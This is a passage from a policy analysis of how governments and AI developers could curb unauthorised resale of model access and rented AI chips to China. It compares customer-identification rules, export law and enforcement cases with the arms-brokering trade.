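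China can claim jurisdiction over relays through both territory and nationality, and its filing rule already gives it a reason to act. But Chinese officials worry about data leaving the country and unregistered services, not about Anthropic's list of supported countries. A relay that satisfied them on both points would still break Anthropic's terms.

A foreign regulator therefore has to work through the companies the relay depends on, several of which are American or do business in the United States.

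| Supplier to the relay | Ground for American authority | What the supplier could do | Why the relay might survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Territory and nationality | Check identities, close accounts | Merchants replace the accounts |
| Start-up that sells its unused credits | Nationality, if American | Stop selling | Sellers in other countries |
| Server host | Territory, for machines in the US | Remove the relay, identify who pays | Hosts in other countries |
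| Card network such as Visa or Mastercard | Nationality | Press banks to stop issuing cards to account merchants | A card for one account looks ordinary |
| PayPal | Nationality | Close the relay's account | Customers in China pay in other ways |
| GitHub | Nationality | Remove advertisements and sponsorship pages | Taobao and Telegram |
| WeChat Pay and Alipay | None over a payment inside China | Close the relay's account if China requires it | No American order applies |

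Customers in China pay relays through WeChat or Alipay, which an American regulator cannot direct. The relay or its merchants then have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI, usually with a foreign card, and the regulator can reach that payment. But card companies would have to distinguish merchants from ordinary customers, and a thousand cards that each pay for one subscription look much like a thousand subscribers unless the bank notices that one person holds them all. Relays that use free credits or stolen accounts make fewer payments of their own, so card controls would affect them least.

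Relays that sell outside China are more exposed to pressure on payments. Those that Wu and colleagues tested all accepted cards or PayPal, so an American order to payment companies could directly disrupt their income. It would have much less effect on the Haidian relay. Such pressure would probably reduce sales to foreign bargain hunters before it affected sales to customers in China.

A relay needs access from the developer of the model it advertises, unless it substitutes another model. The United States could require American developers by law to verify customers and report pooled accounts, without claiming authority over anyone in China. Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. A legal duty would help most by making every American developer check customers to the same standard, since a relay can otherwise get its accounts from the developer with the weakest checks.

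## Checking who the final customer is

Arms exporters had to establish who would receive their goods long before AI companies did. They rely mainly on the end-user certificate, in which the declared recipient states who will hold and use the weapons. When a state is buying, its defence ministry or police normally issues the certificate and promises not to pass the weapons on without the exporting country's consent. The seller or broker attaches it to an export licence application, and officials in the exporting country decide whether to believe it. They can compare the signature with a specimen, or send someone from their embassy to ask the ministry about the order.

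### Forged certificates and genuine ones

Some traffickers forged the document. United Nations investigators found that in the late 1990s dealers had bought Bulgarian weapons for the UNITA rebels in Angola using certificates in Togo's name, most of them fake. A phone call to the right office in Togo could have exposed the forgeries.

Other traffickers found an official who would sign, which is much harder to detect. In February 1999 Burkina Faso's defence ministry issued a certificate that authorised a company in Gibraltar to buy weapons from Ukraine and named Burkina Faso as their final destination. The commander of the presidential guard signed it. Ukraine granted an export licence, and on 13 March a cargo plane landed in the capital, Ouagadougou, with 68 tonnes of arms and ammunition. Within days most of the cargo was on its way to Liberia, which was under a UN arms embargo. Much of it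 travelled in a jet belonging to Leonid Minin, the dealer Italian police arrested the following year. Ukraine could not have detected this by comparing signatures, and if its embassy had called, the officer who signed could have confirmed the order.

Some exporting states also ask for proof of delivery, usually a certificate from customs in the importing country. That would not have stopped this diversion either, since the weapons did arrive in Ouagadougou. An inspector would have had to visit a few weeks later and ask to see them. US embassy staff question or visit buyers before and after delivery under the State Department's Blue Lantern programme. Switzerland began inspections after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria in 2012.

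Inspections find problems that don't show up in paperwork, but few are carried out. Blue Lantern completes a few hundred checks a year, against tens of thousands of licences. Often a fifth or more of these checks have unfavourable results, but officials choose suspicious cases, so the failure rate for all arms exports is probably much lower.

AI sellers have better evidence than arms exporters in one respect, because a customer who rents chips or uses a model has to keep logging in. But a Singapore leasing company that declares its own ownership commits only itself, whereas Burkina Faso's certificate committed a government, which the UN could confront when the weapons reached Liberia.

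### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

The customer-identification rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to collect each prospective customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and internet address, and to determine whether the customer was foreign. For a foreign company, they would also have had to identify the people who ultimately owned or controlled it. Providers could have chosen whether to verify this information with documents or by other means.

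The proposal would have applied the same standard to foreign resellers by making their American supplier responsible for them. The supplier would have had to give BIS a reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request, and close the reseller's account within 30 days of learning that the reseller was not following them. The customers' names would have stayed with the reseller. The risk of losing the supply it depended on would have given the reseller a commercial reason to check its customers.

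A separate part of the proposal would have made providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to also cover American customers who use as much computing power as the most advanced models require, since a domestic laboratory can also produce a dangerous model.

BIS took comments until April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting of training runs. That revocation did not affect the order behind customer identification, which dates from the last days of his first term, so BIS could still finish that part. In September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) still described checks by cloud companies under export law as relevant only if BIS began to regulate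 cloud access.

### Lists of remote users

The customer checks that BIS has imposed apply to chip exports. Its January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China contains the closest thing in AI to an end-user certificate. An exporter seeking case-by-case review must give BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's customer-screening procedures. If the buyer will rent out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

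The screening is meant to exclude military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies, not Chinese companies in general, since the chips are going to China anyway. The list lets officials look for such users themselves before they grant the licence.

BIS also set a licence condition on models trained with the chips. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer the weights of these models to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. BIS has since removed model weights from its control list, so a licence condition can now restrict a transfer that the list does not.

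The exporter's list names the users the buyer intends to serve at the time of the application, but a cloud company's customers change every week. A listed customer may also resell its access to someone else. BIS says it will routinely confirm that relevant parts of these certifications are accurate, but American officials cannot visit a Chinese data centre without Beijing's agreement. They can compare the names with intelligence and company registers, roughly as a licensing officer does with an end-user certificate.

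BIS expected the change to add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but it is hardly enough to obtain and check a cloud company's customer list.

### What it means for a seller to know

The November 2026 rule on remote access has no list. Whether it requires a licence depends on the supplier's "knowledge" of whom the data centre will serve, so what counts as knowledge matters a great deal.

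Export rules define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does. NYU's compliance and enforcement blog quotes the definition, which includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance" of them. The standard came from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, where it has applied since 1988 and is used against companies that pay bribes through agents. It was added to the export rules in 1996. It suits the resale trade because the party with something to hide is usually the buyer's own customer.

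Suppose a data centre operator in Norway leases 2,000 B200s to a company in Singapore. If the company register lists a Beijing parent and the operator has read it, the operator knows about the parent. If the customer is a month old, has no website, pays a year in advance and always logs in during Beijing office hours, the operator is probably aware of a high probability that it has a Chinese parent. A manager could not avoid this by telling the sales team not to ask about owners, because officials can treat that instruction as evidence of wilful avoidance. But if the customer provides a well-forged share register and nothing else looks odd, the operator does not know, and the rule does not require it to apply for a licence.

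Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a seller may rely on what customers tell it unless the information it receives contains "red flags", meaning suspicious circumstances. If there are red flags, the seller must ask about the user, the use and the destination. The seller must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach it.

This guidance lets a seller stay fairly passive until something looks wrong. In November, however, BIS required data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any Chinese ownership or control. An operator that asked no questions now seems to have a much weaker defence if it says it saw no red flags. The duty to obtain a licence still depends on knowledge, so an operator that checks properly and is deceived should not be in breach.

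It is less clear whose knowledge counts. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to the knowledge of "a party". Morrison Foerster say it is the knowledge of whoever is exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips, at the time of that transaction. The second reading is more natural. Under it, if a server maker sold machines in good faith and its customer signs a lease with a Chinese laboratory two years later, the customer is responsible for the lease because it makes the later transfer. Avellar and Grunewald divide responsibility the same way for ordinary resales. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what distributors do with the chips unless they knew of the plan, while a foreign reseller is liable because American law "follows the goods".

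In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a stricter definition of knowledge, based on what a reasonable person would have known, that would also have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". Under that definition, a careless seller could have been treated as having knowledge. The older wording remains in force, which makes it hard to penalise a careless but honest seller for missing a Chinese parent company. The due-diligence requirement partly fills this gap, though companies may reasonably be unsure how far up a chain of shareholders they have to look.

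### The developers' own checks

Neither the January nor the November rule covers access to closed models, so the checks there come from contracts. Anthropic bans use from unsupported countries and by companies majority-owned from those countries, and it checks the identity of some users. It also forbids customers to resell Claude without its approval or to use it to build a competing model.

OpenAI also leaves China off its list of supported countries, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from unsupported places. Its terms forbid customers to trade in API keys or to train competing models on its outputs. Since April 2025, organisations have had to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation presents a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation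 in any 90 days.

An identity document shows that a real person is willing to be associated with an account, but not who owns that person's employer, which is what Anthropic's ownership rule concerns. To apply that rule, Anthropic has to identify shareholders through the customer or company registers, and some registers do not publish them. A company that is exactly half Chinese-owned would pass, as would one whose Chinese investors hold their shares through people whom Anthropic cannot connect to them.

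The merchants who supply relay services already get around identity checks by recruiting people to complete them. The result resembles the Burkina Faso certificate, since the document is genuine and names a real person, but someone else uses the account. OpenAI's 90-day limit raises the cost of doing this, because a merchant needs a new person for almost every account.

Other companies also sell developers' models under their own rules. When OpenAI blocked Chinese traffic in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. A company's access to GPT could therefore depend on whether it went to OpenAI or Microsoft.

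### One request and three sellers

Suppose a programmer at a company in Shenzhen asks Claude to find a bug in a payroll program. The company bought its access from a software consultancy in Singapore. The consultancy has an account with a large aggregator, which has Anthropic's permission to resell and sends all requests through its own account. The consultancy has never mentioned that it resells.

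| Seller | What it can see | What it cannot see without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy in Singapore | The customer's login, payment and internet address | Who owns the customer |
| Aggregator | The consultancy's name, payment and server address | That other companies are using the consultancy's account |
| Anthropic | The aggregator's account, the model and the tokens | The names of the consultancy and the customer |

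Only the consultancy deals with the company in Shenzhen, and it has the least reason to object to the sale. The aggregator sees a customer in Singapore, which is a supported country. Anthropic, the one firm whose terms the sale breaks, is furthest from the Shenzhen company.

The text of the request passes through all three, however, and it may be the best evidence. From a payroll program that calculates Shenzhen social insurance, with comments in Chinese and the employer's name in the file paths, Anthropic could infer a good deal about the customer. It couldn't be certain, because a programmer in Toronto might be working for a Chinese client or on an old copy of the code. Anthropic would also have to read its customers' work to get this evidence.

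Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces both have an optional field where a seller can attach a code for each user. If the aggregator gives every customer a separate code, Anthropic can see that 5,000 requests came from the same customer without learning its name, and can ask the aggregator about that code. But the aggregator knows only the consultancy, so everyone using the consultancy's access would share a single code unless the consultancy passed on codes of its own.

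Access to rented chips passes through a similar chain, but with less evidence of who the final customer is. A data centre normally cannot see what a customer is running, so it has no equivalent of the payroll program. It can see the size of the order, but that would be much less useful to an aggregator handling thousands of small accounts.

### Who should hold the customer's identity

The simplest arrangement is for each seller to check its own customer. The 2024 proposal worked this way, and so does the November rule in practice. The seller has met the customer, knows how it pays and can ask for documents that nobody else needs to see. But restricted users will look for the least careful seller. The consultancy in Singapore, for example, could pass every check the aggregator makes and then resell access to anyone.

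Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors check whether exporters have followed BIS's guidance on customer checks. They favour outside auditors because BIS has few staff and outdated technology, though the administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027. No system for accrediting these auditors exists yet. BIS would also have to write rules against conflicts of interest, because exporters would presumably pay the firms that inspect them. It could model those rules on its January policy, which lets the laboratories that test chips for China earn a fee but bars them from having a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale.

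Alternatively, sellers can pass their customers' identities up to their own suppliers. Nvidia now privately requires this of neoclouds, cloud firms that buy its chips and rent them out, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, which relays a report in The Information. Before Nvidia allocates chips, neoclouds have to submit a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs. Nvidia declined to comment and has published no such requirement.

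Passing customer names up to Nvidia would expose a laboratory that splits its rentals among unrelated suppliers to stay below the November threshold, because the same customer would appear on all their lists. Nvidia could also refuse the next shipment, a quicker penalty than any government could impose. But passing names upward doesn't correct false ones, and a subsidiary may appear under a different name on each list. Nvidia's commercial interests are also a problem, because the company that decides which cloud firms get scarce chips would learn who their customers are and how much computing power those customers want.

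The same conflict would be stronger for models, because an aggregator that gave Anthropic its customer list would be giving it to a company that sells directly to the same customers. Using codes instead of names would avoid most of this conflict, but Anthropic would need an extra step whenever it wanted to know who a customer was.

The third possibility is an independent body that verifies each customer once and gives it a credential. A seller would learn only that the customer was eligible, or that its ultimate parent was in a particular country, and the body would keep the documents. Banks already use something similar. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators created the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that now identifies more than two million companies and other organisations. Accredited issuers check each company's registration. The record is supposed to name the company's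 ultimate parent, but companies can decline to do so on several grounds, including that the law forbids it.

For AI, such a body would help small firms most, because they could check a code instead of investigating a company in the Cayman Islands. It would also make it possible to count one customer's rentals across many suppliers. It would not detect a verified customer who sublets, and a single store of identity documents would be a target for thieves. Governments would also argue over who ran it. A Malaysian operator might accept an identifier from an international body more readily than one from the US Commerce Department.

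The choice can differ between the two kinds of sale. Large compute leases involve a few hundred customers at most sites, so it is practical for sellers to report the names of those above a threshold to one office. A government office would be a better recipient than Nvidia because it does not sell chips. Model access involves millions of people, most of whom pose no risk, so sellers could check identities themselves and send codes instead of names to the developer. The developer could then request names when a pattern looks like a distillation campaign.

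### Costs, and the replies to them

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made the fullest early case for such checks on compute. They borrowed the idea from banking and argued that it need not reduce customers' privacy, because cloud providers already record how much each customer uses for billing. This argument is right about usage but less convincing about identity, since a provider can bill correctly without seeing a passport or a list of shareholders. Five months later, Heim and colleagues were more cautious and called balancing privacy with risk reduction a critical challenge.

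In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on a contractor may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of them collected to check users' ages. Relays and small resellers would be much less able to protect such files, which is an argument for having them hold as few as possible.

To limit the other drawbacks, Egan and Heim mainly proposed a threshold, so that checks would start only when a customer's total number of computing operations suggested work on the most advanced models. A university department or a small start-up would never reach it. Providers can calculate the total from the chip-hours on their invoices. Because the total depends on how long the chips are rented as well as how fast they are, it would distinguish a week's rental from a year's, which the BIS threshold does not. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to publish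 guidance on how providers could share information about their customers without breaking competition law.

A threshold exempts far fewer people when the product is access to a finished model. The developers' rules block a student in Shanghai at her first request, whatever she wants to use the model for, and an ownership rule blocks a Chinese company's lawful sales office in Berlin as well as its laboratory. Stricter checks push some of these people towards relays, where they lose their privacy anyway and may not get the model they paid for. Anthropic could reply that it cannot tell a harmless subsidiary from one that collects training data for its parent. That difficulty is real, but it is a better reason to check heavy users more closely than to ban everyone else.

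These checks would burden small sellers more than large ones. Microsoft can spread the cost of a compliance department over many customers, while a ten-person reseller has to investigate a chain of holding companies itself or turn the customer away. Avellar and Grunewald expect specialised platforms that search corporate filings to do much of this work, and they suggest that language models could review export documents automatically. The burden looks modest for a compute reseller with 30 customers, but an aggregator that adds thousands of accounts a day could not check every owner and would have to limit the checks to its largest accounts.

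A convincing document can also make officials less watchful than no document at all, as the arms-trade case in Ouagadougou showed. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced customer checks as only moderately effective and document checks as weak, because companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership. Inspections can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they had already shipped the real servers before inspectors came, and had filled the site with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

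Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check can be worth having even if people can evade it, provided it makes evasion more expensive. They would combine several checks. Software would continually estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers, and an anomaly would trigger a video inspection or a visit. The argument about expense is stronger for small smugglers and account merchants, whose profits are thin, than for a laboratory seeking a $2 billion lease, because a shell company, shareholders who raise no suspicion and a cooperative law firm cost very little compared with the lease.

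## Finding and punishing illegal intermediaries

Customer checks do little about dishonest sellers. To deter them, a state has to find and punish some of them. American law already has severe penalties for illegal arms brokering. Anyone who wilfully brokers weapons without registering or getting approval faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The State Department can also ban offenders from the arms export trade and, without proving wilfulness, impose civil penalties of more than $1.2 million per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

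### Charges against arms brokers

Prosecutors rarely use the arms brokering offence. The Small Arms Survey found one case by 2004, that of Hemant Lakhani, a British missile salesman. A New Jersey jury convicted him the next year of unlawful brokering, attempting to support terrorists and money laundering, and the judge sentenced him to 47 years in prison. The missile was a dummy and the buyer was a government informant. Later brokering cases are scattered through court records, and nobody seems to have published a total.

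Rami Ghanem, an American living in Egypt, negotiated arms deals for customers in Libya and elsewhere. He pleaded guilty to unlicensed brokering and several other charges, and in 2018 a jury in Los Angeles convicted him of a conspiracy involving anti-aircraft missiles. An appeals court threw out the missile conviction in 2021 because of an error over where the government could try him, but the guilty pleas stood. The brokering charge was useful because it applied to Ghanem as an American, wherever the weapons were.

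Marc Turi, an Arizona arms dealer, asked the State Department for approval to broker weapons for Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In 2014 prosecutors charged him with lying on the applications because they believed the weapons were for Libya. They dropped the case in 2016, shortly before trial. Turi had given the government documents to check his story against, which it would not get from a broker who never applied.

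Prosecutors often charge a middleman with the export itself. Export Compliance Daily (2025) describes an indictment of Cui Guanghai, a Chinese national, and John Miller, a Briton living in the United States, for trying to export missiles, air defence radar, drones and an encryption device. They were acting for a client in China who would pay two to three times what the equipment cost. Serbian police arrested both men in April 2025. Both look like brokers in the ordinary sense, but the charges described are for illegal export.

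Civil settlements with companies have produced larger sums. In 2011 the British arms maker BAE Systems agreed to pay $79 million over 2,591 alleged violations, including unauthorised brokering, failing to register as a broker and failing to report commissions. *Fixing a Broken Brokering Definition* (Riemer, 2013) cites settlements with Raytheon and Meggitt as a warning that subsidiaries of American companies must know their duties under the arms regulations. Those settlements, for $8 million and $25 million in 2013, mainly concerned exports and badly managed authorisations, so BAE is the better example of a penalty for brokering. BAE paid because it wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon. A cloud company that needs Nvidia's chips, or an aggregator that needs Anthropic's permission, would have a similar reason to settle, but a relay in Beijing would not.

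### What Viktor Bout was convicted of

Viktor Bout, a Russian whose cargo planes supplied wars in Angola, Liberia and Sierra Leone, was the best-known arms trafficker of his time. In March 2008 he met two US Drug Enforcement Administration informants in Bangkok who posed as buyers for the FARC, a Colombian rebel group. Bout offered them hundreds of surface-to-air missiles and thousands of rifles, and they told him they wanted to shoot down American pilots.

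In November 2011 a New York jury convicted Bout of conspiring to kill American citizens and officials, to acquire and use anti-aircraft missiles, and to support a terrorist organisation. The judge gave him 25 years, the minimum for the missile charge. The United States exchanged him for the basketball player Brittney Griner in December 2022.

The jury did not consider any brokering offence, or the African deals that had made Bout notorious. American brokering law would have been hard to apply to those deals, since Bout was a foreigner who moved mostly Soviet-designed weapons between other countries. The informants created the link to the United States by telling him whom they planned to attack. The register did not help find or convict him, and an unregistered-brokering charge would have carried a shorter sentence than the missile charge. The register is more useful against people like Ghanem,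 whom American law covers wherever they work.

Undercover buying would be much cheaper in the AI trade. Zhang et al. and Wu et al. have already bought access from dozens of relays for their research. A purchase proves that someone sold a service they called Claude, but selling it breaks only Anthropic's terms. The sale would be more serious if the buyer claimed to work for an institute on the Treasury's blocked list, since a foreigner who causes an American company to serve a blocked party can break sanctions law. Investigators would still have to find out who ran the relay and wait for that person to leave China.

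### Chip smugglers and leasing companies

American prosecutors have brought several cases over AI chips, and the public ones concern hardware shipped to China. In the largest, the Super Micro case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun diverted servers worth billions of dollars.

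Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. The U.S. Department of Justice traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to Hsu and the company, and said that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. It also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, with conspiring to break export law.

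A third case shows how investigators can prove what a middleman knew. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) quotes messages between two of the three defendants, Stanley Yi Zheng and a man named Kelly. After Kelly drafted a message to a potential client, Zheng replied within half an hour: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Under arms brokering law, soliciting the client without approval could alone have been an offence. Chip exporters have no equivalent rule, so prosecutors charged a conspiracy to smuggle.

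There is no public case of the United States prosecuting or fining a company simply for renting out chips that it lawfully held. Until November 2026 there was little legal basis for doing so, and the first penalties under the new rule are unlikely before the February 2027 deadline for existing suppliers.

The blacklisting of Megaspeed, along with its customer Apex, is the closest thing to a punishment for a compute reseller. BIS can add a company to the Entity List because of a risk, without proving a violation, and the listing cuts off future American supplies. This is quick, and severe for a firm that needs new chips every year. However, Megaspeed had bought its hardware long before the listing, and the criminal investigation remains open.

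### Relay operators

As of early December 2026, the Justice Department has not announced charges against anyone for running a relay service. Reselling Claude in China is not an export offence, the operators usually hide their names, and most of the known ones are in China.

Chinese police have gone further and detained the operator of a Shanghai relay, known online as Guapi (瓜皮), for obtaining model access illegally. According to 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly) in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026; roughly, "Is this easy-money business going cold?"), they held him for 37 days and then released him on bail. In May 2026 he announced that he was closing the relay. He had handed over his earnings, expected a conviction and could not refund his customers.

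Shao Shiwei, a Shanghai criminal lawyer interviewed by the magazine, thinks that bypassing a foreign developer's login checks could count as breaking into a computer system. An operator with 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in monthly sales and more than 10,000 users would then face three to seven years in prison. The one reported sentence was lighter. IT之家's *男子用AI破解AI平台接口* (2026) (roughly, "Man uses AI to crack an AI platform's interface") reports that a Shanghai court gave a man a suspended three-year sentence for using more than four million accounts to collect an AI company's free credits and sell them. Both cases depended on how the sellers got their access rather than whether the customers were allowed to have it.

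Beijing's other measures reflect its own concerns about data. When the security ministry warned about relays in June, it asked the public to report any that stole state secrets. *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (roughly, "Beware the data risks of AI relay stations"; 王, 2026) links the warning to a national campaign against abuses in AI services. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign, is not the focus of the investigation.

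Even so, Chinese enforcement may help Anthropic more than one would expect from Anthropic's terms. Shao says that Claude and GPT have no lawful sales channel in mainland China, so a relay that wants to become a legal business has to drop them. Another operator told the magazine that his wholesaler now requires resellers to have an internet-service filing, and that he plans to move to a new platform where developers have authorised every model.

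### Closing accounts and going to court

Developers usually respond by closing accounts. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, says that Anthropic increased its detection after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Both are large companies with offices abroad, so they can get access without a relay.

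A developer can close an account at little expense and without going to court. But the relay or laboratory can open another, and nobody outside the developer can check whether it closed the right account. Developers have also passed information to Congress. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Evidence that names a laboratory's staff could support an indictment better than a list of fake accounts.

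In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had stolen customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service and sold access, along with software for producing images that Microsoft's rules forbid. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and two months later the company named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A suit like this can identify defendants and shut down their American infrastructure even if they never appear in court. Microsoft's case was easier than one against an ordinary relay would be, because the group had stolen keys from clear victims. No comparable suit by Anthropic or OpenAI against a relay in China is publicly known.

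### The tools proposed in Lawfare

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argued in November 2026 that the US government already has the tools to act against the resellers. Another article in Lawfare lists the Entity List, economic sanctions and prosecution under export law as the main tools people have proposed against Chinese distillation. All three exist, but they differ greatly in what they could do to a relay.

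The Entity List hurt Megaspeed because Megaspeed needed chips. Listing a relay would not affect its main supply, which is accounts, because the list does not restrict them. Listing a laboratory that buys from relays would have more effect, since the laboratory also wants hardware.

Treasury sanctions would do more, because they forbid Americans to provide services as well as goods. If the Treasury blocked a relay operator, Anthropic, GitHub, Visa and American server hosts could not knowingly deal with that person. The Treasury can also penalise companies that did not know they were dealing with a blocked person, so Anthropic could be at risk if the operator came back under a false name. That risk would push Anthropic to check accounts more carefully, which may be desirable, but a penalty would punish the victim of the deception. The Treasury would first need the operator's name, and Zhang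 and colleagues found that 15 of 17 sellers gave no verifiable name.

The State Department has a newer sanctions law for trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports its first use, in February 2026, against the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, for dealing in trade secrets stolen from an American company. The case resembles the relay trade in that the target was a foreign middleman. However, the text that Claude sends to a paying customer is hard to call a secret, so the law fits theft of model weights much better than resale of answers.

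Fraud law is a more promising basis for prosecution than export law, which requires an export. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to win a contract can be wire fraud even if the victim suffers no financial loss. Prosecutors could argue that a relay committed wire fraud if it lied to Anthropic about who would use its accounts, even if it paid full price. They would not need a brokering law or a register. Their case would be stronger against relays that use stolen accounts, and easier to bring against American accomplices, such as a start-up that sells its free credits to a broker.

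Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, thinks action against named companies is more promising than action against the market, and notes that Alibaba has a New York stock listing and American operations. He doubts the government would risk such action. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had planned to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Uren's doubt was reasonable in July, but in November Commerce blacklisted Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that was Megaspeed's customer, though over chips.

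### Following the payments

Relay operators who hide their identities still have to collect payment. Chainalysis surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 per cent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows the dollar. Stablecoin payments appear on public ledgers, so an investigator can buy a small amount of access, note the address that receives the payment and see where the money goes next. If it reaches an exchange that verifies its customers' identities, a court order may reveal the account holder's name. The issuers of the main stablecoins can also freeze the coins at an address.

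When the Justice Department recently seized a cloud account used by Huione, a Cambodian conglomerate linked to scam operations, it credited Chainalysis and two other companies with helping voluntarily, according to The Washington Times (2026). Similar help could identify the owner of a relay, but it would not by itself show that the owner had committed a crime.

The survey counts sellers that accept cryptocurrency, not the share of their income that comes from it. A programmer in Shanghai can pay more easily through WeChat, which leaves no trace on a public ledger. Tracing cryptocurrency payments is therefore likely to find relays that serve foreigners before those that serve mainly customers in China. Chainalysis also sells tracing services to police and governments, so it benefits if they think cryptocurrency is important to this trade. The 40 per cent figure is fairly safe from that bias,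 because anyone can check a relay's payment page.

Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rise in the days after a new American model appears, but it says it cannot confirm the cause from the data. The rise could come from laboratories that want to distil the new model, as MiniMax did, or from programmers who want to try it. Either way, a traced payment is usually evidence only of a breach of the developer's terms, unless something else was wrong with the sale.

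Evidence of stolen accounts would be more useful to a prosecutor. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorised and an organisation whose bill reached almost $1 million. Kirk works for Okta, which sells security products, but a prosecutor could use the bills to show a court who was harmed and how much they lost. Okta also found that a seller called Poison Claude had left part of its system exposed, revealing nearly 900 active users. The seller ran on $100 credits that Amazon's cloud service gives to new customers.

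### What follows when a route closes

Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of a ban, because there is too much money in it. His example is two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government kept under export controls until the end of June 2026. He writes that those controls probably would have stopped distillation, but only by effectively stopping everyone from using the models.

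China's crackdown offers a partial test. 脑极体's *AI中转站的生死一梦* ("The life and death of AI relay stations", 2026) reports a rough estimate by people in the trade that 60 to 70 per cent of the relays visible online vanished in the three months after May 2026. But many relays disappear without a crackdown. The article also describes a security team that rechecked a group of relays after six months and found more than 70 per cent of their domains dead. At a steady rate, about 45 per cent would have gone in three months. The police may therefore have closed or frightened off perhaps a fifth of the relays, but this estimate is uncertain because it compares two different samples.

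Many operators also came back under new domains. Team Cymru's scan found more than 10,000 relay servers after those three months, and the trade was still recruiting in November. 元变量's *5毛钱“畅用”1亿额度，揭秘token灰产惊人内幕* (2026) (roughly, "100 million tokens for half a yuan: inside the grey token trade") interviews Chen Kai, a former loan broker who now finds customers for a relay. Restricting one kind of brokering can push brokers into another. China tightened its rules on loan intermediaries in 2025, and Chen says others in his old business have also moved into the relay trade. They already knew how to find small businesses online and pass them to a supplier.

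*Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2010) examined the share prices of arms makers when fighting suddenly worsened in countries under embargo. A company that obeys the embargo should gain nothing. Prices rose for companies based in countries with high corruption, which suggests that investors expected them to break the embargo.

But an embargo that fails to stop the trade can still hurt the buyer. After the UN embargo of 1977, South Africa built its own arms industry and exported artillery, but it could not easily replace its ageing fighter aircraft. By the late 1980s it had lost control of the air over southern Angola to newer Soviet-built jets. More recently, Cui and Miller's client was willing to pay two to three times the cost, a sign that restrictions raise prices.

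The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smuggled servers with Nvidia's B200 cost about 50 per cent more in China than in the United States. Relay customers, by contrast, pay much less for model access than lawful customers in California. Qian reported in ChinaTalk that most buyers could still get access at about a tenth of the official price after Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, so by that measure enforcement had not yet made relays expensive.

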